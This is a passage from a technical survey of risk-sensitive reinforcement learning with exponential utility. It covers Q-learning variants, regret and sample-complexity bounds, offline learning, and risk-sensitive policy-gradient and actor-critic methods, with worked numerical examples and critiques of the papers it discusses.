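x(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(−(γ/δ)·r) · (min x(s′, a′))^δ

with the power inside the average, where it does no harm.

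A drawback is that the table's entries may overflow or underflow to zero. In the two-state process where a risky action earns 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss, with γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, Thoppe and colleagues' bounds on the entries are about 0.000015 and 67,000. At δ = 0.99 the upper bound is about 7 × 10⁴³, too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. A program can store log X and update it without computing the exponentials, which prevents overflow when the values are stored in a table.

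The loss of accuracy remains, and for a risk-averse learner it is worst for the best options. At γ = 0.1, a value of 50 corresponds to X = e^(−0.1 × 50) ≈ 0.0067, where an error of 0.001 in X shifts the value by about 1.4. The same error at X = 1 shifts it by 0.01.

Rare moves cause even more trouble. The true nested value of the risky action in the two-state process is −47.6. If a learner tries the action 100 times and uses the observed frequencies, there is a 37 per cent chance that no bad move occurs. The learner then expects to earn 1 at every step, values the action at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and prefers it to the safe action, which it values at 9. One bad move in the 100 tries gives an estimate of −47.6 and two give −53.8, so the estimate is roughly right if the learner observes a bad move. It takes 459 tries to bring the chance of observing none below 1 per cent.

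### Borkar's Q-learning

Thoppe and colleagues credit Vivek Borkar (2002) with a Q-learning algorithm that updates exponentiated values in long-run problems without discounting. There the optimality equation has Howard and Matheson's eigenvalue λ on the left, and a learner that ignored λ would see its whole table grow or shrink like λⁿ. Borkar's update divides by one fixed entry of the table:

X(s, a) ← X(s, a) + α · [exp(−γr) · min X(s′, a′) / X(s₀, a₀) − X(s, a)]

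where α is a small step size and (s₀, a₀) is any reference pair. The division holds the table at a fixed scale, and the reference entry itself converges to λ. In the earlier example with the option of paying 1.2, it would settle at 0.509, and −log 0.509 gives the gain of 0.675. Borkar proved convergence with probability 1, which leaves open how many moves the learner needs.

### Transforming the temporal-difference error

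The *temporal-difference error* is the amount by which a move surprises the table:

d = r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) transformed the temporal-difference error instead of the rewards. Their learner multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the learner risk-averse. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with proving convergence.

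Under this rule, the table stops moving, on average, when the weighted surpluses balance the weighted shortfalls, so each entry is an *expectile* of r + δ·max Q(s′, a′). The learner takes a new expectile at every step, which makes the criterion nested. It does not optimise an exponential utility, or any other utility, of the return. For the gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 100, κ = 0.5 gives 33.3, and as κ approaches 1 the value falls towards the worst outcome. Doubling every reward doubles the expectile, so κ has no unit, and the same κ makes sense for stakes of 50 and of 1000. However, the expectile penalises rare, large losses much less than the exponential objective does. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 has a value of −2.9 at κ = 0.5, while its exponential certainty equivalent at γ = 0.1 is −54.

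Shen and others (2014) generalised the idea to a family of utility functions applied to d, again with a convergence proof. The entry Q(s, a) then settles where the average of u(d) is zero. For

u(d) = (1 − exp(−(γ/δ)·d)) / (γ/δ)

solving that condition gives exactly the nested exponential equation for Q. The average is outermost here too, so a single move gives an unbiased update, and the learner never stores an exponentiated value. Fei and colleagues note that neuroscientists have used this kind of learning to model human choices.

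The two methods have the same fixed point but are not equally good at reaching it. Suppose the entry for the risky action again starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01. If the learner averages exponentiated values, the first bad move takes the entry to −47.6, and 100 uneventful visits then raise it to about −39. If the learner transforms the error instead, u turns the bad move's error of −89 into about −177,000, and the entry drops to about −1,770. Positive errors become at most δ/γ = 9 after the transformation, so the entry rises by at most 0.09 per visit and needs about 19,000 visits to climb back near −47.6. An exponential u therefore requires clipping the transformed error or using very small steps.

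### RSVI and RSQ

None of these results bounds the number of samples needed. Fei and colleagues proved the first such guarantees for exponential utility when the learner has no simulator and must explore. Their process runs in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, so the total and nested criteria coincide. They measure *regret*, the certainty equivalent of the best policy minus that of the learner's policy, summed over K episodes.

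Their Q-learning algorithm, RSQ, keeps a separate table for each step of the episode and computes

w = (1 − α)·exp(−γQ(s, a)) + α·exp(−γ(r + V(s′)))

where V(s′) is the largest entry for s′ at the next step. It then sets

Q(s, a) = −(1/γ)·log(w − α·b) if γ > 0, and −(1/γ)·log(w + α·b) if γ < 0

and caps the result at the largest return still possible. The number b is an exploration bonus, which raises the estimates of rarely tried actions so that the learner tries them. Raising Q means lowering exp(−γQ) when γ is positive and raising it when γ is negative, so the sign of the bonus depends on the attitude to risk. The bonus is proportional to |exp(−γH) − 1| and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. RSVI, the companion algorithm, stores all past moves and recomputes plain averages after every episode. RSQ does without the stored data.

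The learner is looking for a risk-averse policy, but it explores as boldly as a risk-neutral learner. Every untried action starts at the highest possible value, so the learner tries it, however dangerous it turns out to be.

With S states, A actions and T = KH steps in total, the regret of RSQ is at most of order

λ(|γ|H²) · √(H⁴·S·A·T), with λ(u) = (exp(3u) − 1)/u

up to logarithmic factors. RSVI has √(H³·S²·A·T) in place of the root. When γ goes to zero, λ goes to 3 and the known risk-neutral bounds return.

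The exponent in the regret bound for RSQ contains H². All certainty equivalents lie between 0 and H, so even a learner that never learns anything has a regret of at most KH. With γ = 0.1 and episodes of only 10 steps, the RSQ bound drops below KH only after about 10²⁷ episodes per state–action pair, leaving out constants and logarithms. Fei and colleagues also proved that any algorithm whose regret grows like √T must have a factor of about exp(|γ|H/2) in its regret. They called their algorithms nearly optimal on that basis, although the exponent is of order H² in their upper bound and only of order H in their lower bound.

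### The exponential Bellman equation

In *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) traced the excess to the analysis and the size of the bonus. The 2020 proof follows the error in V backwards from the end of the episode. At each step the error passes through an exponential and a logarithm, which can magnify it by a factor of exp(|γ|H), and over H steps these factors multiply to exp(|γ|H²).

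The remedy is to follow the error in the exponentiated value, using

exp(−γQ(s, a)) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(−γ(r + V(s′)))

which they call the *exponential Bellman equation*. It is Howard and Matheson's multiplicative recursion in a new role. One step backwards now multiplies the error by exp(−γr), which is at most exp(|γ|), so the whole episode contributes at most exp(|γ|H). The proof takes a logarithm only once, at the start of the episode. For a risk-averse agent the factors exp(−γr) are all at most 1, so the errors never grow on the way back, and the exponential cost arises in that last logarithm.

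The new bonus is proportional to |exp(−γ(H − h + 1)) − 1| at step h, so it shrinks as the episode nears its end and less reward remains at stake. Fei and colleagues calculate that the old constant bonus would have left a factor of exp(2|γ|H). The revised algorithm, RSQ2, has a regret of order

(exp(|γ|H) − 1)/(|γ|H) · √(H³·S·A·K)

again up to logarithms. At γ = 0.1 and H = 10, this drops below KH after about 30 episodes per state–action pair. At H = 100 it takes about 500 million.

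### Why rare failures need many samples

The remaining exponential factor comes from the problem, not the algorithms, as an episode with a single decision illustrates. Two actions each lead either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Action A leads to the bad state with probability exp(−10), about one in 22,000, and action B does so twice as often. Their mean returns differ by less than 0.005, but at γ = 0.1 the certainty equivalent is 93.1 for A and 89.0 for B.

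A learner can't tell A and B apart without seeing failures. In 22,000 tries of each it sees, on average, one failure of A and two of B, which is weak evidence that B fails more often. It needs about 260,000 tries of each for the expected difference in failures to reach two standard deviations.

How rare is the worst kind of failure? Let L be |γ| times the range of possible returns, which is the range measured in risk tolerances. In the example, L = 10. With N tries, the certainty equivalent has a standard error of roughly √(ratio/N)/|γ|, where the ratio is the variance of exp(−γ·return) divided by its squared mean. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that this ratio is at most

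(exp(L) + exp(−L) − 2)/4

The maximum occurs when the worst outcome has probability 1/(1 + exp(L)) and the best outcome has the rest, so that failures and successes contribute equally to the average of exp(−γ·return). Rarer failures would hardly affect the objective, and the learner would see more common ones sooner. For L = 10 and γ = 0.1, a standard error of 1 takes about 550,000 tries, whereas the standard error of the mean return is below 1 after a single try.

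Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, build a full decision process around this example. The agent chooses how long to wait, then moves down a tree of states to a leaf and picks an action there, which leads to the good state or the bad one. One combination of time, leaf and action has a slightly higher chance of reaching the good state than all the others. A learner has to test a number of combinations proportional to S·A·H, and failures are rare in each. For a risk-seeking agent, success is rare instead, and the learner has to find the combination that succeeds more often.

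Essakine and Vernade observe that the same ratio equals the χ² divergence, another measure of distance, between the tilted distribution of runs from the previous section and the original one. The learner samples from the original distribution but needs averages that depend on the tilted one, so it needs more samples as the distance between them grows.

This result describes the worst case. Learning is far easier in a process whose bad outcomes are common or not much worse than the rest. Essakine and Vernade also replace the episode length in the exponent with G, the largest total reward that any run can collect. If the total reward in an episode of 100 steps is at most 1, the factor at γ = 0.1 is exp(0.1), about 1.1, rather than exp(10).

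### Closing the gap in the exponent

In *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2026, first published in 2025), Mortensen and Talebi proved the first upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed under the nested criterion with discounting. They assume a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and runs value iteration on the nested equation. The bounds cover both positive and negative γ. The sufficient number of samples grows like exp(2|γ|/(1 − δ)) and the necessary number like exp(|γ|/(1 − δ)), where 1/(1 − δ) is the effective length of the process.

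In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues closed the gap between exp(2L) and exp(L), where L is now |γ|/(1 − δ), without changing the algorithm. At γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, these factors are 485 million and 22,000. The average of the exponentiated value can be as small as exp(−L), and the error must be small relative to that average. If the analysis uses only the fact that the samples lie between 0 and 1, the error is of order 1/√N, and making it small relative to exp(−L) takes about exp(2L) samples. But a variable that lies between 0 and 1 and has a tiny average also has a tiny variance, and using this reduces the requirement to about exp(L).

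Essakine and Vernade had used the variance in the same way a few months earlier, for the undiscounted total criterion. Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, learns from whole episodes without a simulator. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the exponentiated values, and stops when the gap between them is small enough, relative to the value, to guarantee a policy within ε of the best. If it runs without stopping, the leading term of its regret has the factor exp(|γ|H/2), whose exponent matches the 2020 lower bound. In a test on an eight-state process, it had less regret than the earlier algorithms, and its advantage grew with |γ|.

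Their proof does not carry over to discounted problems because the exponentiated equation contains the power δ. The proofs of the best risk-neutral bounds don't carry over either, since they rely on the return being a sum.

The bounds determine the exponent but are much less informative about the number of samples a user would need. For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, Bahrami and colleagues' theorem guarantees an error of at most 1 with 95 per cent confidence from about 4.6 trillion sampled next states per state-action pair. The lower bound, without its constants, is about 2 million. The gap includes a factor of 1/(1 − δ)², here 10,000, which they leave as an open problem.

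### Q-learning for the nested criterion

Thoppe and colleagues avoid the strong assumption of a simulator that answers any query. Their algorithms learn from a single trajectory, but only for risk-averse agents. They converge with probability 1 to the solution of the nested equation, and so to its optimal stationary policy, provided that the behavior policy keeps visiting every state–action pair and mixes fast enough.

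One algorithm keeps two tables. The table g tracks the average inside the logarithm, and Q moves towards −(δ/γ)·log g in much smaller steps, so g stays close to the current average. If the moves are independent draws, the expected error after n of them falls almost as fast as n^(−1/2). The other algorithm keeps only the exponentiated table x and changes one entry per move, so it needs less memory and computation and has only one step size to tune. Its convergence is harder to prove because the nested equation is a contraction in distances between the logarithms of the entries, whereas the update averages the entries themselves. Thoppe and colleagues prove a rate close to n^(−1/2) only for a version of this algorithm with a single number in place of the table.

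These rates describe how the error depends on n, but not how large the constants are. Mortensen and Talebi's lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns from such samples, so in the worst case the constants must grow exponentially with γ/(1 − δ).

### Learning from a fixed data set

In medicine or transport, a learner may have records of past decisions but no permission to experiment. In their November 2026 paper on offline learning, Bahrami and colleagues treat this case for the nested criterion and both signs of γ. They assume that the recorded transitions are drawn independently from the states and actions that some past policy visited. Their algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, estimates the transition probabilities from the records and runs value iteration with a penalty subtracted from every reward. The penalty is large for state-action pairs that are rare in the records, because an offline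 learner can't try them to improve its estimates. A learner that can explore adds a bonus for such pairs instead.

The amount of data needed depends on how well the records cover the best policy. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy uses a pair, capped at 1/S, to how often the records contain it. The quantity d is how often the best policy visits its least visited state. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, assumes a small ε, and uses E = exp(|γ|/(1 − δ)).

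| Setting | Criterion | Samples that suffice | Samples that any method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 2025 analysis | nested | S·A·E² / (γ²ε²(1 − δ)²) | S·A·E / (γ²ε²) |
| Simulator, 2026 analysis | nested | S·A·E / (γ²ε²(1 − δ)²) | S·A·E / (γ²ε²) |
| Whole episodes | total, undiscounted | S·A·H·exp(\|γ\|G) / (γ²ε²) episodes | the same |
| Fixed records | nested | S·C·E / (d·γ²ε²(1 − δ)²) | S·C·E / (γ²ε²(1 − δ)) |

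The simulator rows apply to learning the values. Learning a policy within ε of the best multiplies the sufficient number of samples by up to S or 1/(1 − δ)², whichever is smaller.

Bahrami and colleagues compare their offline learning result with an earlier one by Runyu Zhang, Hu and Li (2024). The earlier result allows approximate value functions in place of tables, but it covers only risk-averse agents, has E² in place of E, and requires records that cover every policy under perturbed transition probabilities, whereas C concerns only the best policy.

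Dividing by d is a serious weakness especially for risk-averse problems, because a cautious policy often avoids certain states. In the two-state process, the best policy never enters the bad state, so if the process starts in the good state, d is zero and the guarantee is vacuous. Bahrami and colleagues list removing d as an open problem.

The penalty is also very conservative. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and 20 million recorded transitions, it stays at its maximum of 100 until a state-action pair has appeared about 750,000 times. Since no value can exceed 100, the algorithm treats every pair with fewer appearances as worthless, even a perfectly safe one.

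## Policy gradients with exponentially weighted returns

The learners in the previous section estimate a value for each action in each state and derive a policy from those values. A robot arm has too many states and actions to list a value for each pair, so engineers often use a neural network to choose the actions and adjust its parameters θ directly. *Policy gradient* methods use sampled runs to estimate how the objective changes with θ, then move θ a small step in the direction that increases the objective.

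### Weighting each run

Let p(τ) be the probability of a run τ under the current policy π(a | s), and G(τ) its return. The exponential objective is J = −(1/γ)·log E[exp(−γG)], and its derivative with respect to θ is

∇J = −(1/γ) · Σ ∇p(τ) · exp(−γG(τ)) / E[exp(−γG)]

where the sum runs over all possible runs. Substituting ∇p = p·∇log p turns the sum back into an average. The logarithm of p(τ) is a sum of logarithms of transition probabilities, which do not depend on θ, and of action probabilities, which do. Hence

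∇J = −(1/γ) · E[ w(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ], with w(τ) = exp(−γG(τ)) / E[exp(−γG)]

The vector ∇log π(a | s) is the *score* of the action and points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The gradient of the ordinary expected return has the same form, with G in place of −w/γ. When γ is positive, every run moves the policy away from its own actions, and the runs with the lowest returns have the largest effect. The weights w average 1, and multiplying the original distribution of runs by them gives the tilted distribution.

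Many algorithms drop the logarithm and maximise −(1/γ)·E[exp(−γG)]. Both objectives have the same optimal policies, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out. But without the logarithm, the gradient is no longer divided by E[exp(−γG)], so a risk-averse learner's updates shrink as its returns improve. At γ = 0.1, raising all returns from 0 to 90 makes the updates about 8,100 times smaller.

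### Rewards earned before the action

In the ordinary policy gradient, the learner can weight each action by the return from that action onwards, which is less noisy than the full return. It can ignore earlier rewards because, given everything that happened before the action, the expected score ∇log π is Σ π·∇log π = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0, so a past reward times the score averages to zero.

In the ordinary policy gradient, rewards earned before an action are an added term, which can be dropped because its product with the score function averages to zero. When the return is exponentiated, those rewards become a multiplicative factor, as rewards do in Howard and Matheson's recursion. This factor can't be dropped, because it multiplies the product of the score function and the exponentiated future return, which generally doesn't average to zero. With a risk-averse objective, actions taken after a poor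 start therefore get more weight than actions taken after a good one.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a run starts with a reward of 0 or 10, and the agent then picks one action with a policy that can't distinguish the two starts. Action A adds 1 if the first reward was 0 and nothing if it was 10, while action B adds nothing if the first reward was 0 and 3 if it was 10. At γ = 0.5, the certainty equivalent of the total reward is 2.36 for A and 1.38 for B, so A is better. A learner that drops the first reward computes 0.44 for A and 0.98 for B, so it learns B. If the policy had separate parameters for the two starts, dropping the first reward would only change the size of each gradient step, but a neural network shares its parameters among all states.

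Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, derive a version of the gradient that needs no whole runs:

∇J = −(1/γ) · Σ_s ρ\*(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · exp(−γ(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here Q and V are certainty equivalents of the future return, and ρ\*(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the tilted distribution. Past rewards now enter through ρ\*.

### What a baseline does

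Because the expected score is zero, a learner can add to the weight of an action any number that does not depend on that action. Such a *baseline* leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make the estimate less noisy. Adding 1/γ gives

∇J = (1/γ) · E[ (1 − w(τ)) · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

The update now makes actions more likely if they come from runs with w below 1 and less likely if w is above 1. As γ approaches zero, (1 − w)/γ approaches G − E[G], the ordinary policy gradient weight with the average return as a baseline.

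*Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) finds this limit and concludes that the risk-sensitive gradient automatically has lower variance than the ordinary one. The variance is lower only if the learner adds 1/γ to the weight. Otherwise, the weight for small γ is about −1/γ + G − E[G]. At γ = 0.01, every run then has a weight near −100, whatever its return, and the effect of this constant cancels only when averaged over many runs. The paper mentions subtracting a further baseline as an optional improvement, but it is essential at small γ.

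### One bad run out of four

In a batch of four runs with returns 10, 10, 10 and 0, and with γ = 0.5, the factor exp(−γG) is 0.0067 for each good run and 1 for the bad one. The bad run therefore has 1/1.0202, or 98 per cent, of the total weight. The *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 1.04 out of 4, so the learner estimates the tilted average of the scores from roughly one run.

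| γ | Share of the bad run | Effective sample size | Certainty equivalent of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35% | 3.78 | 6.99 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 3.15 | 6.43 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 1.87 | 5.23 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.04 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.39 |

Once the learner adds the baseline, the weights (1 − w)/γ at γ = 0.5 are 1.95 for each good run and −5.84 for the bad one. The ordinary weights G − 7.5 are 2.5 and −7.5, so the two sets differ only by a constant factor. This is always true when a batch contains only two different returns, so risk aversion can change the direction of the update only when there are at least three. If the returns are 10, 10, 5 and 0, the run with return 5 has an ordinary weight of −1.25 and an exponential weight of +1.40. A risk-neutral learner makes that run's actions less likely because 5 is below average, while the risk-averse learner makes them more likely because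 they avoided a return of 0.

If the fourth run had also returned 10, all the weights would be zero, and so would the gradient estimate. Increasing the batch size helps only slowly. In a batch of 100 runs where one returns 0 and the rest return 10, the effective sample size is still only 2.8. The next section covers the alternative, which is to sample bad runs more often instead of giving a few of them very large weights.

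### Policy search on a badminton robot

Nass and colleagues avoided the problem of earlier rewards by treating a whole episode as a single decision. They drew a controller's parameters from a Gaussian distribution, ran the controller for one episode, and updated the Gaussian's mean and variance with the exponential gradient. They also showed that a small step of relative entropy policy search, an established method, follows the same gradient with a negative γ, so that method is inherently risk-seeking.

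In a simulated portfolio problem with 30 assets, over 10 random seeds, raising γ from 0.1 to 10 lowered both the mean and the spread of returns, as the theory predicts. In a two-dimensional toy model of badminton, in which the agent chooses the racket's speed, a very risk-averse agent hit the shuttlecock short of the target and a very risk-seeking one hit it too far. In a simulation of the full robot arm, with 35 episodes per update and 5 seeds, policies with γ = 1 or 2 ended with a higher mean reward than the risk-neutral policy. But the variance results were inconclusive, and the more risk-averse policies hit harder, contrary to the toy model. Nass and colleagues write that they did not manage to train skills of varying riskiness.

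They attribute this partly to the hardware and partly to exploration. The Gaussian's variance makes the returns vary, and a risk-averse learner can't distinguish this variation from risk in the environment. In their one-dimensional test problem, a risk-averse update always reduced the exploration noise, so the learner may stop exploring before it finds a good controller. The risk-seeking update could point away from the optimum because it favored the noise itself.

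### Risk-sensitive REINFORCE and its critic

REINFORCE is the standard Monte Carlo policy gradient, in which the learner plays an episode and then weights each action's score by the return that followed. In 2021 Noorani and Baras replaced that return with its exponential and called the method R-REINFORCE. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, restate it with further analysis. In the notation used here, the update for the action at time t is proportional to

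−(1/γ) · exp(−γG_t) · ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

where G_t is the discounted return from t onwards.

This update drops the rewards earned before each action. Those rewards and the action's score both depend on the state the process has reached, so they are not independent. Noorani and colleagues argue that they are, and therefore treat the exponential of the earlier rewards as a constant factor. In the example with actions A and B, the update learns B. It also restarts the discounting at every action, so the coefficient stays at γ instead of shrinking to γδ^t as it would under the total criterion. R-REINFORCE is therefore not an exact gradient method for its original objective.

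Noorani and colleagues also argue that the exponential already includes a baseline. Expanding −(1/γ)·exp(−γG) gives −1/γ + G − γG²/2 + ⋯, and they treat every term except G as the baseline. Only the constant −1/γ is a baseline in the usual sense, because the other terms depend on the return and therefore on the action. Those terms make the method sensitive to risk.

Their second algorithm, R-AC, is an *actor-critic* method, meaning that a second network, the critic, estimates values so that the policy network, the actor, can learn after every step. The critic learns X(s), the average of exp(−γ·return) from state s, by moving it towards exp(−γr)·X(s′)^δ. Noorani and colleagues present this target as an approximation to the total criterion that becomes exact as δ approaches 1. It is also the exact equation of the nested criterion with coefficient γδ. The actor then compares the target with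 X(s), which serves as a baseline. (As printed, the actor's update divides by the absolute value of the risk parameter. For a risk-averse agent this reverses the sign, and the actor would learn to prefer the worse actions.)

They tested both algorithms on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link pendulum. They trained with one pole or link length and tested on others, using 10 seeds. On the cart, the pole length was 0.5 in training and between 0.2 and 0.8 in testing. All methods had about the same mean return at the training length, but the return of the risk-averse policies fell less at other lengths. The risk-neutral actor-critic needed 5,000 episodes to match what R-AC reached in 2,000. On the pendulum, REINFORCE without a baseline failed to solve the task, while R-REINFORCE did about as well as REINFORCE with a baseline. The risk-averse R-AC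 policies were more robust on the pendulum only to small changes in length.

These results are weak evidence about risk aversion, because risk-seeking versions also learned faster and were often more robust than the risk-neutral ones. This suggests that part of the benefit came from a change in the size or noise of the updates. The robustness guarantee that Noorani and colleagues prove doesn't cover this experiment. The guarantee is that if the altered environment's distribution over runs has a KL divergence of at most ε from the original, the mean return is at least the certainty equivalent minus ε/γ, and this limits the probability of a low return. The cart's physics is deterministic, so a longer pole leads to states that had probability zero in training, which makes the divergence infinite.

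Vivek Borkar, who devised the risk-sensitive Q-learning of the previous section, also analysed an actor-critic algorithm for exponentiated costs with Guin and Bhatnagar in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation* (2025). They prove that it converges as the number of steps goes to infinity, and report that it outperformed other recent algorithms in numerical experiments.

### A critic that stores the logarithm

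Granados and Pacheco trained a critic like R-AC's on the cart problem with γ at 1, 0.1, −0.1 and −1. For positive γ, the critic's estimates and gradients were almost zero, and for negative γ they were orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary value network. Training produced a good policy for only one of the four settings. Their algorithm, *risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic* (rsEAC), changes the critic in three ways.

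The network outputs x = log X(s, a) instead of X itself. If y is the logarithm of the target, the gradient of the squared error in X is proportional to

e^x · (e^x − e^y) = e^(x + max(x, y)) · f(x, y)

where f always lies between −1 and 1, so only the leading factor can overflow. The algorithm then subtracts a constant from the exponents x + max(x, y) of all transitions in a batch. The constant is the smallest exponent in the batch for a risk-averse agent and the largest for a risk-seeking one. Finally, it clips the result to the range from −5 to 5. With these changes the critic led to optimal policies on the cart problem at all four settings.

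Clipping makes the algorithm much less averse to rare disasters, though it remains averse to ordinary variation. The experiments do not measure this effect. With clipping, no transition can have more than e^5, or about 148, times the weight of another. In the two-state process with γ = 0.1, the certainty equivalent of the state after the risky action is −54. If the smallest exponent in the batch is 0, the clipped updates balance at x = 0.6, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of −6.

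The actor learns *off-policy*, from stored transitions that earlier policies generated. Its policy is deterministic, so the update follows the slope of Q with respect to the action and contains no exponential weights:

Σ_s ρ(s) · ∇μ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a), at a = μ(s)

where μ(s) is the action that the policy picks. The exact gradient uses the tilted visits ρ\* for ρ. Granados and Pacheco use the states in the stored data instead and leave out a term that is hard to estimate. They prove that small steps of this kind improve the policy in every state, but only when each state has its own parameters.

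They first tried the exponential Bellman equation without a network on a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, where the agent slips to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.2. Risk-averse agents took the long way round, and risk-seeking ones walked along the edge. They then tested the full algorithm on simulated robots, adding zero-mean noise to the reward in one part of the space. A risk-averse agent should avoid that part, while a risk-neutral one is indifferent to the noise.

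| Task | Noise in the risky region | Seeds | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | standard deviation 1 | 5 | R-AC | rsEAC avoids the region at γ = 1, seeks it at γ = −1, with high return; R-AC learns poor policies |
| Swimmer, HalfCheetah | standard deviation 10 | 10 | R-AC, MVPI, Gini deviation | rsEAC beats R-AC and is comparable to MVPI |
| Ant | standard deviation 7 | 10 | the same | rsEAC beats R-AC and MVPI |

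Mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) penalises the variance of the reward at each step. The third competitor penalises the Gini deviation of the return, another measure of spread. In the last three tasks the robot earns the same for moving left or right, so it can avoid the noise while losing almost no reward. These tests therefore show whether an algorithm learns to avoid risk, but little about how well it trades reward against risk. Granados and Pacheco chose γ for rsEAC from 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05, but for R-AC from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1, so R-AC never had the mildest setting, which is numerically the easiest.

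### A variational critic and its bias

Jonnalagadda and colleagues avoid the exponential altogether. Their algorithm, Relaxed-RS-AC, works with the nested criterion and the scaled value v = −γV, for which the difficult term is log E[exp(v(s′))]. The variational identity implies that, for any distribution q over next states,

log E_p[exp(v(s′))] ≥ E_q[v(s′)] − KL(q‖p)

where p is the true transition distribution. The critic learns a model q of the transitions and uses the right-hand side. Since it doesn't know p, it replaces the KL term with the log-probability that q gives to the observed next state, and its target becomes

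−γr + δ · (v(s′) + log q(s′ | s))

The actor uses the method of simultaneous perturbations, which does not need the gradient of the policy. It shifts all parameters by a small amount in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs both versions, and moves towards the version with the higher value estimate from the critic.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that the target is biased. The bound is tight only if q is the tilted distribution, but the algorithm fits q to the observed transitions, so q approaches p. At q = p, the gap in the bound is log E[exp(v)] − E[v], which is the entire risk adjustment. By their analysis, this leaves ordinary risk-neutral learning with an extra term for the entropy H of the transitions, which measures how unpredictable they are. They bound the resulting error in v by δ/(1 − δ) times the largest sum of this gap and the entropy.

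Their analysis is in units of v. Dividing by −γ to return to units of reward gives

V(s) = r + δ · E[V(s′)] + (δ/γ) · H(s)

For a risk-averse agent, the entropy term adds a bonus for unpredictable transitions, although the agent should prefer predictable ones. In the two-state process with γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, always taking the risky action has a nested value of about −54 and a risk-neutral value of 0.92, but the relaxed critic values it at 5.5 even with a perfect model q. The error vanishes where both the transitions and the policy are deterministic.

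The experiments used 5 seeds. On CliffWalking, a deterministic grid with a cliff along one edge, the average path had 17.0 steps for the risk-averse agent (γ = 0.01), 15.45 for the risk-neutral agent (γ = 0) and 15.0 for the risk-seeking agent (γ = −0.01). The risk-averse agent kept furthest from the cliff. Its path length also varied most, with a standard deviation of 1.63, against exactly 0 for the risk-seeking agent. An entropy term that rewards randomness in the risk-averse agent and penalises it in the risk-seeking agent would produce this pattern.

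In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the agent saw only the current blood glucose and chose the insulin dose. For one adult profile, the risk-averse agent (γ = 0.01) kept glucose stable, while soft actor-critic, a common risk-neutral algorithm, drove it down to fatal levels. In a portfolio task, Jonnalagadda and colleagues trained on prices from 2013 to 2019, chose γ = 0.01 using 2020 prices and tested on 2021 to 2023. This setting earned 22 per cent with a Sharpe ratio (mean return divided by its standard deviation) of 0.06. The best competitor, a distributional method that optimises conditional value at risk, earned 47 per cent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.66. Every version with γ at or below zero lost at least half its money.

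Jonnalagadda and colleagues claim that the main advantage is controllability, with γ moving the portfolio smoothly from defensive to return-seeking, but their results do not show this. Returns were 22 per cent at γ = 0.01, 24 per cent at 0.05 and 46 per cent at 0.1, so the most cautious setting earned the most. The Sharpe ratios at 0.05 and 0.1 were also negative, which is impossible for a single series of returns with a positive total, so the reported values may be averages over seeds that differed widely.

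### Choosing γ

Most experimenters pick γ by trial and error. On the cart problem, Noorani and colleagues found that a small positive γ gave stable behaviour and that its exact size mattered little. Granados and Pacheco list the need to tune γ for each task as a limitation of their method.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues propose a rule. Run the risk-neutral policy, estimate the mean and variance of its return, and set

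γ = k · |mean| / variance, with k between 0 and 1 for a risk-averse agent

To second order, the risk premium is then k/2 times the mean return, so k = 1 means giving up about half the mean return. They check that the third and fourth terms of the expansion are small compared with the variance term. For a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6, k = 1 gives γ = 0.025. The variance term is −30, the third and fourth terms are −5.0 and +6.9, and the exact certainty equivalent is 32.

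The rule's weakness is that it depends on where zero is. By the delta property, adding 500 to both prizes should not change any choice. But the mean rises to 560, so the rule gives γ = 0.233, and the gamble is worth only 3.9 more than its worst outcome, down from 32. If the mean return is zero, the rule gives γ = 0.

It is safer to choose γ based on the range of the returns. Jonnalagadda and colleagues use the Hoeffding bound introduced earlier for discounting, which keeps the certainty equivalent within |γ|·D²/8 of the mean, where D is the width of that range. For example, if D is 100 and a loss of at most 10 in the average return is acceptable, any |γ| up to 0.008 meets that limit without further checks. They note that the bound is very cautious for long processes, where the possible range of returns is far wider than the range that usually occurs.

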